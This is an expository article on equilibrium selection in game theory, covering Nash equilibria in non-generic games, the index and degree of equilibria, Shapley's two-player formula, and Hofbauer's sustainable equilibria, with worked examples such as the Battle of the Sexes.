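# Axioms for selecting equilibria in non-generic games

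## Finite games, Nash equilibria and non-generic games

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several people or organisations, called players, each make a choice and the result for each depends on the choices of all. A game is a complete description of the players, their available choices and how they value the results. A solution concept is a rule that determines, for every game, which ways of playing it count as reasonable. The most widely used is Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced in 1950. It is a collection of plans, one per player, such that no player gains by changing only their own plan.

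Many games have several Nash equilibria and some have infinitely many, so theorists have spent decades looking for stricter rules for choosing among them. In almost all games, in a precise sense, there are finitely many equilibria, and they change smoothly when the payoffs change slightly. The exceptions, called non-generic games, typically contain exact ties between payoffs. They are much more common in practice than "almost all" suggests.

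### Strategies, replies and equilibrium

A finite game in normal form consists of a finite set of players, a finite set of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff function, which gives every player a number for each combination of pure strategies. The players choose simultaneously and independently. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, so a pure strategy is the special case with probability 1 on a single option. A profile lists one strategy for each player. If player $j$ uses the pure strategy $a_j$ with probability $s_j(a_j)$, then player $i$'s expected payoff from the profile $s$ is

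$$u_i(s)=\sum_{a}\Big(\prod_{j}s_j(a_j)\Big)\,u_i(a),$$

where the sum runs over all combinations $a$ of pure strategies.

A mixed strategy can be interpreted as the other players' uncertainty about what a player will do. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) describe this interpretation, due to John Harsanyi and Robert Aumann, in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*. Each player has a definite preference, perhaps because of small private differences in his payoffs, so nobody needs to randomise. This avoids the objection, which many people share, that it is odd for a player to toss a coin over an important decision.

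A strategy is a best reply to the other players' strategies if no alternative gives a higher expected payoff against them, and an inferior reply if some alternative does. A mixed strategy is a best reply exactly when every pure strategy in the mix is one. A player who mixes in equilibrium must therefore be indifferent between the pure strategies in the mix, which makes mixed equilibria easier to compute.

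A strategy is strictly dominated if another of the player's strategies, pure or mixed, gives a higher payoff whatever the opponents choose. It is weakly dominated if another strategy, pure or mixed, never gives a lower payoff and gives a higher one against at least one combination of opponents' strategies.

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other players' strategies. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one if players may use mixed strategies. Some games have no pure equilibrium, such as matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Hillas and Kohlberg sketch a proof that maps each profile to the set of profiles in which every player best-replies to it. An equilibrium is a fixed point of this map, meaning a profile that belongs to its own image, and Kakutani's fixed-point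 theorem guarantees that one exists.

The usual case for the concept is that a theory of rational play should not defeat itself. As van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, puts the argument, players who know what the theory recommends should have no reason to depart from it, so a theory that recommends one strategy to each player must recommend a Nash equilibrium. The converse is much less convincing. Take this game from Govindan, Laraki and Pahl (2020), in *On Sustainable Equilibria*, where player 1 picks the row, player 2 picks the column, and player 1's payoff comes first:

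| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **t** | (1,1) | (0,0) |
| **b** | (0,0) | (0,0) |

The profile (b, r) is a Nash equilibrium, since neither player can get more than 0 by changing strategy alone. But t weakly dominates b and l weakly dominates r, so it is hard to see why anyone would play this way. A refinement is a solution concept that keeps only some of the Nash equilibria. Admissibility, the requirement that nobody use a weakly dominated strategy, removes (b, r).

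### A generic game: the Battle of the Sexes

In the Battle of the Sexes two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. With the payoffs that Govindan and colleagues use, the game is:

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **t** | (3,2) | (0,0) |
| **b** | (0,0) | (2,3) |

Both (t, l) and (b, r) are strict equilibria, meaning that each player's strategy is the only best reply to the other's. At (t, l), switching would reduce player 1's payoff from 3 to 0 and player 2's from 2 to 0. The same holds at (b, r) with the roles reversed.

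To find the third equilibrium, let $p$ be the probability of t and $q$ the probability of l. Player 1 gets $3q$ from t and $2(1-q)$ from b, which are equal when $q=2/5$. Player 2 gets $2p$ from l and $3(1-p)$ from r, which are equal when $p=3/5$. So player 1 plays t with probability 3/5, player 2 plays l with probability 2/5, and each expects 6/5, which is worse for both than either pure equilibrium. There is no other mixed equilibrium, because a player who is not indifferent plays a pure strategy, and the other player then has a single best reply.

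To see how typical this picture of three separate points is, we fix the players and their strategies and let the payoffs vary. A game of this size has eight payoffs, two in each of four cells, so it is a point in eight-dimensional space. In general, the dimension is the number of players times the number of pure profiles. *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) defines a property as generic if it holds on an open and dense set of games whose complement has measure zero. Open means that a game in the set stays in it under small enough changes of payoff. Dense means that any game outside the set has games in the set arbitrarily close to it. Measure zero means that payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution give a game outside the set with probability zero.

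The relevant property here is regularity. An equilibrium is regular if, near it, the equilibrium is a smooth function of the payoffs. The mixed equilibrium above passes this test: raise player 1's payoff at (t, l) from 3 to $3+\varepsilon$, and player 2's probability of l slides from 2/5 to $2/(5+\varepsilon)$. Van Damme gives a general criterion. Every equilibrium solves a system of equations with one equation per player and pure strategy, namely the probability of that strategy times its payoff advantage over the player's current average, set equal to zero. After removing one redundant equation for each player, the Battle of the Sexes leaves

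$$p(1-p)(5q-2)=0,\qquad q(1-q)(5p-3)=0.$$

The two profiles where the players miss each other also solve this system without being equilibria, which is harmless. An equilibrium is regular if the matrix of partial derivatives of the left-hand sides has a nonzero determinant there. The determinant is 6 at each of the two pure equilibria and $-36/25$ at the mixed one, so all three are regular. The sign of the determinant gives the equilibrium's index, an integer that the main solution concept for generic games uses.

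Harsanyi proved in 1973 that almost all normal-form games are regular, meaning that all their equilibria are regular. A regular game has a finite, odd number of equilibria, and in each one, every pure strategy that a player does not use is an inferior reply.

### A non-generic game with one row

Now suppose player 1 has a single strategy and player 2 has two:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | (3,2) | (2,2) |

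Player 1 has nothing to decide and player 2 gets 2 either way, so every profile is an equilibrium. The equilibria form an interval, with one for each probability $q$ of L between 0 and 1. They differ for player 1, whose expected payoff is $2+q$.

Four numbers describe a game of this size, and the games in which player 2's two payoffs are equal form a three-dimensional subset of that four-dimensional space. Any small change that makes these payoffs unequal eliminates the interval of equilibria. If L becomes worth slightly more than 2 to player 2, only $q=1$ remains; if slightly less, only $q=0$. The game also fails van Damme's criterion, because player 2's equation is $q(1-q)(2-2)=0$, which holds for every $q$ and has derivative zero.

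When equilibria come in continuous families, the natural unit is the component, a maximal connected set of Nash equilibria. The Battle of the Sexes has three components, each a single point, and the one-row game has one, the whole interval. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, showed that every finite game has finitely many components. This holds because finitely many polynomial inequalities define the set of equilibria, and any such set has finitely many connected components.

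Ties need not produce intervals of equilibria, though. The game with the weakly dominated equilibrium (b, r) has exactly two equilibria, both isolated. Regular games have an odd number of equilibria, so this game is not regular. Regularity fails at (b, r), where t and l are unused best replies. Adding any small positive amount to player 1's payoff at (t, r) eliminates this equilibrium.

### Why ties are common

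Restricting attention to regular games seems a reasonable working assumption when everyone moves once and at the same time, but it fails when people move in sequence. The argument for it is that real payoffs never tie exactly, so theorists can ignore other games. Rudov and colleagues come close to this position, writing that, arguably, "only regular equilibria are relevant for economic modeling".

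Theorists describe sequential play by a game tree, also called the extensive form. Its branches are the available actions, and payoffs sit at its end points. A pure strategy for a tree is a full plan, with an action for every situation in which the player might have to move, including situations that the plan itself rules out. Listing all such plans turns the tree into a normal-form game. Pahl and Pimienta (2024), in *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, work with a small entry game that shows what happens. Player 1 first chooses Out, which ends the game with 2 for each player, or In. After In the two players choose simultaneously, player 1 between L and R and player 2 between ℓ and r. The normal form is:

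| | ℓ | r |
|---|---|---|
| **Out, L** | (2,2) | (2,2) |
| **Out, R** | (2,2) | (2,2) |
| **In, L** | (3,1) | (0,0) |
| **In, R** | (0,0) | (1,3) |

The four cells in the top half all lead to the same end point of the tree, so they hold the same payoffs, and they would still match if the 2s were replaced by any other pair of payoffs. A four-by-two normal form has sixteen payoffs, but the tree has five end points and therefore only ten payoffs to vary. Whatever those payoffs are, the tree's normal form lies in a ten-dimensional subspace of the sixteen-dimensional space of four-by-two games. As van Damme warns, the normal form of any nontrivial tree is not regular, so Harsanyi's theorem may be of limited use for games that are first described as trees.

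The equilibria of the entry game form two components. One is the single profile in which player 1 plays In and L and player 2 plays ℓ. The other contains every profile in which player 1 stays out and player 2 plans to play r with probability at least 1/3. When that probability is 1/3, In followed by L earns player 1 $3\times 2/3=2$, the same as staying out, and a higher probability of r lowers this payoff. Player 2 never has to carry out the plan, so any probability in this range is a best response. Player 1 can also divide probability between the two Out rows in any way.

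So even a tree with generic payoffs can have infinitely many equilibria, but it has only finitely many equilibrium outcomes, where an outcome is the probability distribution over end points that a profile produces. Govindan and Wilson (2001), in *Direct Proofs of Generic Finiteness of Nash Equilibrium Outcomes*, proved this for every tree with perfect recall, meaning that no player forgets what he knew or did. The entry game has two equilibrium outcomes, staying out and the payoff pair (3,1). Since outcomes vary continuously with strategies and only finitely many occur in equilibrium, all equilibria in a connected component have the same outcome. In the one-row game, by contrast, every $q$ gives a different outcome, because the tie is in the payoffs of the tree itself.

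### Choosing a rule by its properties

Most refinements exclude equilibria only in non-generic games. Govindan and colleagues point out that perfect equilibrium, proper equilibrium and the various notions of stable sets, which all test equilibria against small mistakes in play, exclude nothing in a regular game. All three equilibria of the Battle of the Sexes survive them. Another rule keeps only the sustainable equilibria, each of which can be made the only equilibrium by adding or deleting suitable inferior replies. This rule does exclude equilibria in regular games, including the mixed one in the Battle of the Sexes, but it selects nothing in the one-row game. It remains open which equilibria, or sets of equilibria, a solution concept should select when it has to apply to every finite game, including those with ties, and what reasons could favour one such concept over another.

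One could go on proposing definitions and testing them on examples. According to Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, that is roughly how the field proceeded until 1986, with each refinement built to capture one line of reasoning. Kohlberg and Mertens turned the procedure around. They first listed properties that a good solution concept should have and then looked for a concept that had them. Their abstract names three conditions that seem necessary:

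- backward induction, which asks that plans make sense at later points in a tree, even points that play never reaches;
- iterated dominance, which asks that a solution hold up when one deletes dominated strategies in succession;
- invariance, which asks that irrelevant details in the description of a game leave its solutions unchanged.

In the entry game, such conditions eliminate the whole component of equilibria in which player 1 stays out. Out gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and In followed by R gives at most 1, so the last row is strictly dominated. Once that row is deleted, ℓ weakly dominates r, because player 2 gets 2 from either column if player 1 stays out, but 1 from ℓ and 0 from r if player 1 enters and plays L. Once r is deleted too, player 1 gets 3 from entering and 2 from staying out, so Out is also deleted. Only In, L and ℓ remain.

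Kohlberg and Mertens then defined a solution concept that selects sets of equilibria and satisfies most, but not all, of the properties they had listed. They did not "feel ready" to turn the list into a system of axioms from which the solution would follow. Later theorists did so, though not all of them chose the same axioms.

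## The index of an equilibrium

The index of an equilibrium is an integer that measures how the equilibrium responds to small changes in the game. A regular equilibrium has index +1 or −1. The main solution concept for generic games keeps the equilibria with index +1, and one proposal for extending it to all games classifies whole components of equilibria by their index. The index comes from fixed-point theory, and it applies to games because there are maps whose fixed points are exactly the Nash equilibria.

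### Nash's map and the sign of a determinant

Nash used such a map in 1951 to prove that equilibria exist. Start from any profile $\sigma$. For each player $i$ and pure strategy $s$, compute what $i$ would gain by switching to $s$ while the others keep to their strategies $\sigma_{-i}$, and count a loss as zero:

$$\phi_{i,s}(\sigma)=\max\{0,\;u_i(s,\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma)\}.$$

Then add these gains to the probabilities and rescale, so that the probabilities sum to 1 again:

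$$f_{i,s}(\sigma)=\frac{\sigma_{i,s}+\phi_{i,s}(\sigma)}{1+\sum_{t}\phi_{i,t}(\sigma)}.$$

At an equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so every $\phi$ is zero and $f$ leaves the profile unchanged. At any other profile some player has a profitable switch. That player is also using at least one pure strategy that does no better than his current average. Its $\phi$ is zero, so the rescaling lowers its probability and $f$ changes the profile.

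Govindan and colleagues illustrate the map with a coordination game in which two players each choose L or R and get 1 each if they match, 0 otherwise. If both play L with the same probability $x$, the map reduces to a function $f$ of $x$, with $f(x)=x/(1+x-2x^2)$ for $x\le 1/2$ and $f(x)=1-f(1-x)$ for $x>1/2$. It takes 0.4 to about 0.37 and 0.6 to about 0.63, so it moves play away from the mixed equilibrium at 1/2 and towards the pure ones at 0 and 1.

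The index depends on the displacement $d(\sigma)=\sigma-f(\sigma)$, which is zero exactly at the equilibria. The Jacobian of $d$ is its matrix of partial derivatives after one redundant probability is dropped for each player. If the determinant of the Jacobian is not zero at an equilibrium, the index is the sign of that determinant. In the coordination game the Jacobian is a single number, the slope of $d$. The slope of $f$ at the mixed equilibrium, 1/2, is 3/2, so the slope of $d$ there is −1/2 and the index is −1.

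In *The Index +1 Principle*, McLennan (2016) points out that the index is easy to see on a graph when $f$ has one variable. A fixed point has index +1 where the graph crosses the diagonal from above to below, and −1 where it crosses from below to above.

The determinant for Nash's map does not give the index at the pure equilibria, because the function is approximately $x-x^2$ near $x=0$, so the slope of $d$ is zero there. A map due to Gül, Pearce and Stacchetti avoids this problem. As Govindan and Wilson describe it in *Characterization of Hyperstability*, the map adds each pure strategy's expected payoff to its probability, then takes the mixed strategy nearest to the resulting list of numbers. At a strict equilibrium, each player's strategy has probability 1 and a strictly higher payoff than the alternatives, so the nearest mixed strategy is that same pure strategy. This remains true if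 the profile shifts a little, so the map is constant near the equilibrium, the Jacobian of $d$ is the identity matrix, and the index is +1. This argument covers every strict equilibrium of every finite game.

Changing maps midway is legitimate because the index does not depend on the map. Govindan and colleagues credit Demichelis and Germano with the general result, which covers all maps that vary continuously with the payoffs and whose fixed points are the equilibria of each game. McLennan gives an argument for a related class that shows why it should be true. Suppose a rule of adjustment never moves a player in a direction that lowers his payoff and leaves a profile unchanged only if it is an equilibrium. This rule can be blended gradually into Nash's map. At a profile that is not an equilibrium, Nash's map strictly improves some player's payoff and the other rule does not undo this, so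 the blend also moves the profile. The fixed points therefore stay the same throughout the blending, and the index cannot change because it is an integer that varies continuously.

Van Damme's equations for the Battle of the Sexes gave determinants of 6, 6 and −36/25, which have the same signs as the three indices. Those equations measure movement towards better payoffs, the opposite direction from $d$, and reversing an equation multiplies the determinant by −1. The two reversals cancel here, but with an odd number of equations one has to flip the determinant's sign to get the sign of the index.

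### The degree: the same number from the payoffs

One can also define the index by varying the payoffs instead of the map, in which case it is called the degree. For fixed players and pure strategies, the equilibrium graph is the set of pairs $(G,\sigma)$ in which $\sigma$ is an equilibrium of the game $G$. Kohlberg and Mertens proved that there is a one-to-one correspondence $h$ between this graph and the space of games that is continuous in both directions. Applying $h^{-1}$ to a game gives a pair $(G,\sigma)$, and keeping only $G$ gives a map from the space of games to itself. The degree of a regular equilibrium $\sigma$ of $G$ is the sign of this map's Jacobian determinant at $h(G,\sigma)$.

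The coordination game illustrates the theorem. Suppose both players get a bonus $g$ for choosing L, and consider only equilibria in which both play the same way. Both playing L is an equilibrium if $g\ge -1$, and both playing R is one if $g\le 1$. Between these values there is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each plays L with probability $x=(1-g)/2$. Plotting $x$ against $g$ gives one unbroken curve, which runs rightwards along $x=0$ as far as $g=1$, turns back along the mixed equilibria to $g=-1$, and then runs rightwards again along $x=1$. The curve can be straightened into a line, like the line of possible bonuses. The pure equilibria are on the stretches that run rightwards and have degree +1, while the mixed ones are on the stretch that runs leftwards and have degree −1.

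Govindan and Wilson explain why degree and index agree. In a version of the theorem that varies only bonuses of this kind, one encodes an equilibrium $\sigma$ of the game with bonuses $g$ as the sum $z=\sigma+G(\sigma)+g$, where $G(\sigma)$ lists the expected payoffs of the pure strategies. The mixed strategies nearest to $z$ are $\sigma$, so one can recover $g$ as $z-\sigma-G(\sigma)$. Written in terms of $z$, this expression is also the displacement of the Gül, Pearce and Stacchetti map, so the two definitions use the same function.

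### Shapley's formula for two players

With two players, each player's payoff is linear in the opponent's strategy, and the index reduces to two determinants. Lloyd Shapley introduced this version in 1974. At a regular equilibrium both players mix over the same number $k$ of pure strategies. Let $A$ and $B$ be the $k\times k$ matrices of payoffs to player 1 and player 2 on those strategies. If all payoffs in the game are positive, then

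$$\text{index}=(-1)^{k+1}\,\operatorname{sign}(\det A\cdot\det B).$$

Adding a constant to all of one player's payoffs changes no best reply, so one can always make the payoffs positive first. In matching pennies, with payoffs of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, both determinants are zero without this shift. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that needs no shift. It replaces $\det C$ with $\Delta(C)$, the determinant of the matrix formed by adding to $C$ a column of −1s on the right, a row of 1s below, and a 0 in the corner. Adding a constant to every entry of $C$ leaves $\Delta(C)$ unchanged. When payoffs are positive, $\Delta(C)$ is $\det C$ divided by the player's equilibrium payoff, so the two have the same sign.

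The table shows Shapley's formula applied to three games, after adding 1 to every payoff in the Battle of the Sexes and in the coordination game, and 2 in matching pennies. In the coordination game each player has three strategies, and both get 10 if they match and 0 otherwise.

| Game | Equilibrium | $k$ | $\det A$ | $\det B$ | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | (t, l) | 1 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
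| | (b, r) | 1 | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| | mixed | 2 | 11 | 11 | −1 |
| Matching pennies | mixed | 2 | 8 | −8 | +1 |
| 3×3 coordination | three pure equilibria | 1 | 11 | 11 | +1 each |
| | three half-half mixtures of two strategies | 2 | 120 | 120 | −1 each |
| | equal mixture of all three | 3 | 1300 | 1300 | +1 |

The indices sum to +1 in each game. The two mixed equilibria with $k=2$ in the smaller games have indices of opposite sign, which $\Delta$ explains. For a 2×2 matrix with rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$, $\Delta = a-b-c+d$, which is positive if the player wants to match and negative if he wants to mismatch. The mixed equilibrium has index −1 if both players want to match or both want to mismatch, and +1 if one wants to match and the other to mismatch.

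The coordination game also shows that a mixed equilibrium can have index +1 in a game that has pure equilibria as well. With $n$ strategies instead of three, there is one equilibrium for every non-empty set of strategies. Those that mix over $k$ strategies have index $(-1)^{k+1}$, and the total is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\binom{n}{k}(-1)^{k+1}=1.$$

Shapley arrived at the index by studying the Lemke–Howson algorithm, which finds an equilibrium of a two-player game by following a path. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021) gives a shorter proof of his result that the two ends of such a path have opposite index. Each pure strategy has a label, and a point carries that label if the strategy is unused there or is a best reply. Every label is present at an equilibrium, and also at an artificial starting point where nobody plays anything. If one chosen label is allowed to be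 missing, the points that carry all the others form paths and loops, and the ends of the paths are the equilibria and the artificial point. Each step along a path replaces one column of a determinant, which reverses its sign, and a swap of two columns before the next step reverses it back. The last step has no swap after it, so the two ends of a path have opposite signs. The artificial point has index −1 by convention. Since the ends come in pairs of opposite sign, a nondegenerate game (the two-player condition that ensures that all equilibria are regular) has $r$ equilibria of index +1 and $r-1$ of index −1.

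This count implies that a regular game with $m$ pure equilibria has at least $m-1$ mixed ones, a result McLennan attributes to Gül, Pearce and Stacchetti. Every pure equilibrium of a regular game is strict and has index +1. Since the indices sum to 1, at least $m-1$ equilibria have index −1, and these are all mixed.

Once an equilibrium is known, computing its index takes only a determinant calculation. Finding an equilibrium of index +1 is harder. Kontogiannis and colleagues proved that this problem is complete for the complexity class PPADS, which contains PPAD, the class for which finding any equilibrium is complete. Nobody has shown that the two classes are equal.

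Shapley's formula does not extend to three or more players, where payoffs involve products of the opponents' probabilities. For an isolated equilibrium in which every player uses every strategy, *Index and Robustness of Mixed Equilibria* (Pahl 2026) shows that the index equals the degree, at the equilibrium, of the system of polynomials that give the payoff differences between pure strategies. It also shows that the index of such an equilibrium can be any integer. Regular equilibria, by contrast, can only have index +1 or −1.

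### The index of a component

In a non-generic game, the determinant may be zero or an equilibrium may not be isolated, so the index must be defined for components. The index of a component is the sum of the indices of the equilibria close to the component in a regular game close to the original.

This makes sense only if all nearby regular games give the same sum. Govindan and Wilson explain why they do. Suppose a region surrounds the component, and neither the region nor its boundary contains any other equilibria. Because the boundary is closed and bounded, there is a $\delta>0$ such that at every profile on it, some player can gain at least $\delta$ by switching strategies. If every payoff changes by less than $\delta/2$, the better strategy loses less than $\delta/2$ and the current one improves by less than $\delta/2$, so switching is still profitable and the boundary still contains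 no equilibrium. As the payoffs change, equilibria inside the region can shift, merge and vanish, but none can cross the boundary, so the sum of their indices stays the same.

A region without equilibria has index 0, so if a component's index is not zero, every game with sufficiently similar payoffs has an equilibrium near that component.

In the game from the previous section with payoffs (1,1) at (t, l) and (0,0) everywhere else, the doubtful equilibrium (b, r) is isolated but not regular, and its index is 0. If the payoffs at (b, r) change to $(\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$, with $\varepsilon$ small and positive, (b, r) becomes a strict equilibrium with index +1. A mixed equilibrium also appears, in which t and l each have probability $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Its index is −1 because both players want to match, and it approaches (b, r) as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The two indices sum to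 0. If the payoffs at (b, r) are $(-\varepsilon,-\varepsilon)$ instead, t strictly dominates b and l strictly dominates r, so (t, l) is the only equilibrium. The sum near (b, r) is again 0 because there are no equilibria there. The strict equilibrium (t, l) accounts for the whole total of +1.

In the one-row game, a small change that breaks player 2's tie leaves a single equilibrium. This equilibrium is strict, so the interval has index +1.

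In the entry game, the equilibrium in which player 1 enters and plays L and player 2 plays ℓ is strict, so it has index +1. Since the indices of all components sum to +1, the component in which player 1 stays out must have index 0. A small change in payoffs confirms this. Suppose player 2 gets slightly more from ℓ than from r when player 1 stays out. Since In followed by R is never a best reply, player 2 now strictly prefers ℓ against anything player 1 would play. Staying out is optimal only if player 2 is likely enough to play r, so no equilibrium remains near that component.

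Indices greater than 1 also occur in simple games. McLennan discusses a family that Balkenborg and Vermeulen call minimal diversity games, in which everyone gets 0 if all players choose the same strategy and 1 otherwise. With two players and at least three strategies each, the equilibria form two components. One is the profile in which both players mix equally over all strategies, and the other contains all the profiles in which the players never choose the same strategy. By Shapley's formula, the equal mixture has index $(-1)^{m+1}$, where $m$ is the number of strategies per player. The other component therefore has index 0 when $m=3$ and +2 when $m=4$. Govindan and colleagues construct a three-player game with only two equilibria, both isolated, whose indices are −1 and +2.

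### Changes that leave the index alone

In every finite game, including non-generic ones, the indices of the components sum to +1. McLennan argues that one can deform any map of the strategy space into itself until it sends every profile to the same profile. The space is convex, so the deformation can proceed in straight lines without any fixed point leaving the space, and the sum of the indices doesn't change. The final constant map has one fixed point, with index +1, so the original sum is also +1.

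Deleting inferior replies leaves the index of an equilibrium unchanged. McLennan proves this for a component too, if the deleted strategies are inferior replies to every equilibrium in it. Near these equilibria the deleted strategies are never best replies, so the best-reply map uses only the remaining strategies and the index is the same in both games. By the same argument, adding inferior replies doesn't change the index either. This invariance also gives the indices of the 3×3 coordination game without determinants. Each half-half mixture keeps its index when one deletes the third strategy, which leaves a 2×2 game with two strict equilibria, so the mixture must have index −1. Since the indices of all the equilibria sum to +1, the full mixture has index $1-3+3=+1$.

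Deleting unused best replies can change an equilibrium's index. At (b, r) in the game above, t and l are unused best replies. Deleting them leaves (b, r) as the only profile and changes its index from 0 to +1. Deletion can also reverse the sign. Govindan and colleagues describe a three-player game with a single equilibrium, whose index must be +1, and show that deleting unused best replies leaves that equilibrium regular with index −1.

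The index also survives the addition of duplicate strategies. Suppose that player 1 in the Battle of the Sexes gets a third row that pays exactly what the mixture of 3/5 on t and 2/5 on b pays:

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **t** | (3,2) | (0,0) |
| **b** | (0,0) | (2,3) |
| **x** | (9/5, 6/5) | (4/5, 6/5) |

Player 1 can now produce his equilibrium mixture by playing x, by mixing t and b as before, or by any combination of the two. The mixed equilibrium has become an interval, so the game is no longer regular. But (t, l) and (b, r) are still strict, so each has index +1 and the interval has index −1, as the single point did.

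The general proof uses the fact that payoffs depend on a profile only through the mixture of original strategies it is equivalent to. One can therefore compute best replies in the larger game by translating a profile into the smaller game, finding best replies there and translating them back. The translation does not affect the index because of a basic property: composing two maps in either order gives the same index. For copies of pure strategies, McLennan proves the stronger result that the index stays the same even if the copies' payoffs differ slightly from the originals'. For duplicates of mixtures, the result is due to Govindan and Wilson.

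A component's index is the same in all equivalent games. If the index is not zero, the guarantee of a nearby equilibrium therefore holds in all of them, so the component is hyperstable in the sense of Kohlberg and Mertens. Pahl and Pimienta proved the converse for two-player game trees with generic payoffs.

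## Sustainable equilibria, the solution for generic games

Roger Myerson proposed in 1996 that an equilibrium deserves attention if a society could adopt it as a norm, and he called such equilibria sustainable. Josef Hofbauer later defined this idea precisely, and in regular games the equilibria that satisfy his definition are exactly those with index +1. Sustainability therefore gives a reason to prefer equilibria with index +1, which the definition of the index alone does not.

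### Norms in culturally familiar games

According to Govindan and colleagues, Myerson starts from the idea that people rarely play a game in isolation. When two members of a society play a Battle of the Sexes, other pairs have played it before, so the game is "culturally familiar" and both players know how it usually ends. An equilibrium then describes a norm, and it is sustainable if it could become the norm in some society.

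We can easily imagine a society in which everyone plays (t, l). People in player 2's role would prefer the other outcome, but anyone who tries for it alone gets 0 instead of 2. A society that plays (b, r) is equally stable. In the mixed equilibrium, 3/5 of the people in the first role choose t and 2/5 of those in the second choose l. Nobody gains by deviating, but people also have no reason to keep these proportions. Suppose the share of l rises to one half. Then t yields 3/2 and b yields 1, so more people choose t. Once 70 per cent choose t, l yields 1.4 and r yields 0.9, so more people choose l as well, and the society ends up at (t, l). A small shift towards r leads to (b, r) in the same way.

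Myerson looked for an existing concept that gives this result and rejected two candidates. Persistent equilibrium, which Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet introduced in 1984, excludes the mixed equilibrium here, but the equilibria it selects can change when one adds duplicate strategies to a game. The other candidate, the evolutionarily stable strategy, comes from biology and does better against any nearby strategy than that strategy does against itself. Many games have none, including rock–paper–scissors, where the only equilibrium is the equal mixture. It earns zero against any other mixture, the same as that mixture earns against itself.

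Myerson ended by conjecturing that the index determines whether an equilibrium is sustainable. He suggested that someone might develop a theory of the index from fixed-point theory, apparently unaware that Gül, Pearce and Stacchetti, among others, had already done so.

### Hofbauer's definition

Hofbauer's definition rests on two premises. The first is that an equilibrium's sustainability depends only on the strategies that are best replies to it, because a strategy that does strictly worse against an established norm should not affect whether the norm lasts. The second is that an equilibrium is sustainable if it is the only one in its game.

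Hofbauer combines the premises by comparing pairs $(G,\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is an equilibrium of the game $G$. Two pairs are equivalent if deleting every inferior reply to the equilibrium from each game leaves the same game and equilibrium, up to the names of players and strategies. (This differs from equivalence between games, which means having the same reduced normal form.) An equilibrium $\sigma$ of $G$ is sustainable if $(G,\sigma)$ is equivalent to some pair $(\bar G,\bar\sigma)$ in which $\bar\sigma$ is the unique equilibrium of $\bar G$.

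Every strict equilibrium passes immediately. All other strategies are inferior replies to it, and deleting them leaves a game with a single profile. This may look like a cheap victory, since it removes the alternatives by hand. But one can also make a strict equilibrium unique while leaving every original option in place. Govindan and colleagues do this for (t, l) in the Battle of the Sexes by adding a row x and a column y. The table lists player 1's payoffs on the left and player 2's on the right:

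| | Player 1: l | r | y | Player 2: l | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **t** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **b** | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **x** | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

At (t, l), player 1 gets 3 from t and would get 1 from x, while player 2 gets 2 from l and would get 1 from y. Both new strategies are therefore inferior replies to (t, l), so the new game paired with (t, l) is equivalent to the old game paired with (t, l).

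Against l, r and y, b gives player 1 payoffs of 0, 2 and −2, while x gives 1, 4 and −1, so x strictly dominates b. Likewise, against t, b and x, r gives player 2 payoffs of 0, 3 and −2, while y gives 1, 4 and −1, so y strictly dominates r. No equilibrium uses a strictly dominated strategy, so we can remove b and r. In the reduced game, t strictly dominates x because 3 exceeds 1 and 0 exceeds −1, and l strictly dominates y for the same reason, so only (t, l) is left.

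The new strategies eliminate the other two equilibria because they are not inferior replies to those equilibria. At (b, r), player 1 can now get 4 from x instead of 2, and at the mixed equilibrium, 14/5 instead of 6/5. The same construction works for a strict equilibrium of any finite game. Each player gets one new strategy that strictly dominates all their original strategies except the equilibrium one. Once those dominated strategies are removed, the equilibrium strategy dominates the new one.

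With two players, it is enough to add strategies for one of them, as von Schemde showed in *A Geometric-Combinatorial Approach to Index and Stability in Bimatrix Games*. In the Battle of the Sexes, a single new column with payoffs (1,1) against t and (0,4) against b is enough. This column strictly dominates r. Once r is removed, t strictly dominates b, and once b is removed, l is better than the new column.

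### The theorem and its easier half

Hofbauer conjectured that a regular equilibrium is sustainable if and only if its index is +1. Arndt von Schemde and Bernhard von Stengel proved this for two players in 2008, and Govindan and colleagues proved it for any number of players. The indices in a regular game sum to +1, so every regular game has a sustainable equilibrium. It also follows that sustainability rules out slightly less than half of all equilibria.

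One direction follows from known facts about the index. Suppose $\sigma$ is sustainable, so that $(G,\sigma)$ is equivalent to a pair $(\bar G,\sigma)$ in which $\sigma$ is the only equilibrium of $\bar G$. The indices of the equilibria of $\bar G$ sum to +1, so $\sigma$ has index +1 in $\bar G$. Deleting inferior replies to $\sigma$ does not change its index, and $G$ and $\bar G$ are the same game after this deletion. So $\sigma$ also has index +1 in $G$.

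This is why adding strategies like x and y cannot make the mixed equilibrium of the Battle of the Sexes unique. Its index stays at −1 however many inferior replies one adds, so the rest of the enlarged game must contribute +2 and therefore contain at least one other equilibrium.

### Constructing a game in which the equilibrium is unique

The converse requires a larger game for every equilibrium with index +1, including the mixed ones. Govindan and colleagues start from a map whose fixed points are the equilibria of $G$. They change the map far from $\sigma$ until $\sigma$ is its only fixed point, then add strategies whose payoffs reproduce the effect of the change. Their example is the earlier coordination game with payoff 1 for a match, in which both players play L with probability $x$. The game has equilibria at $x=0$, $1/2$ and $1$, and the aim is to make $x=1$ the only one.

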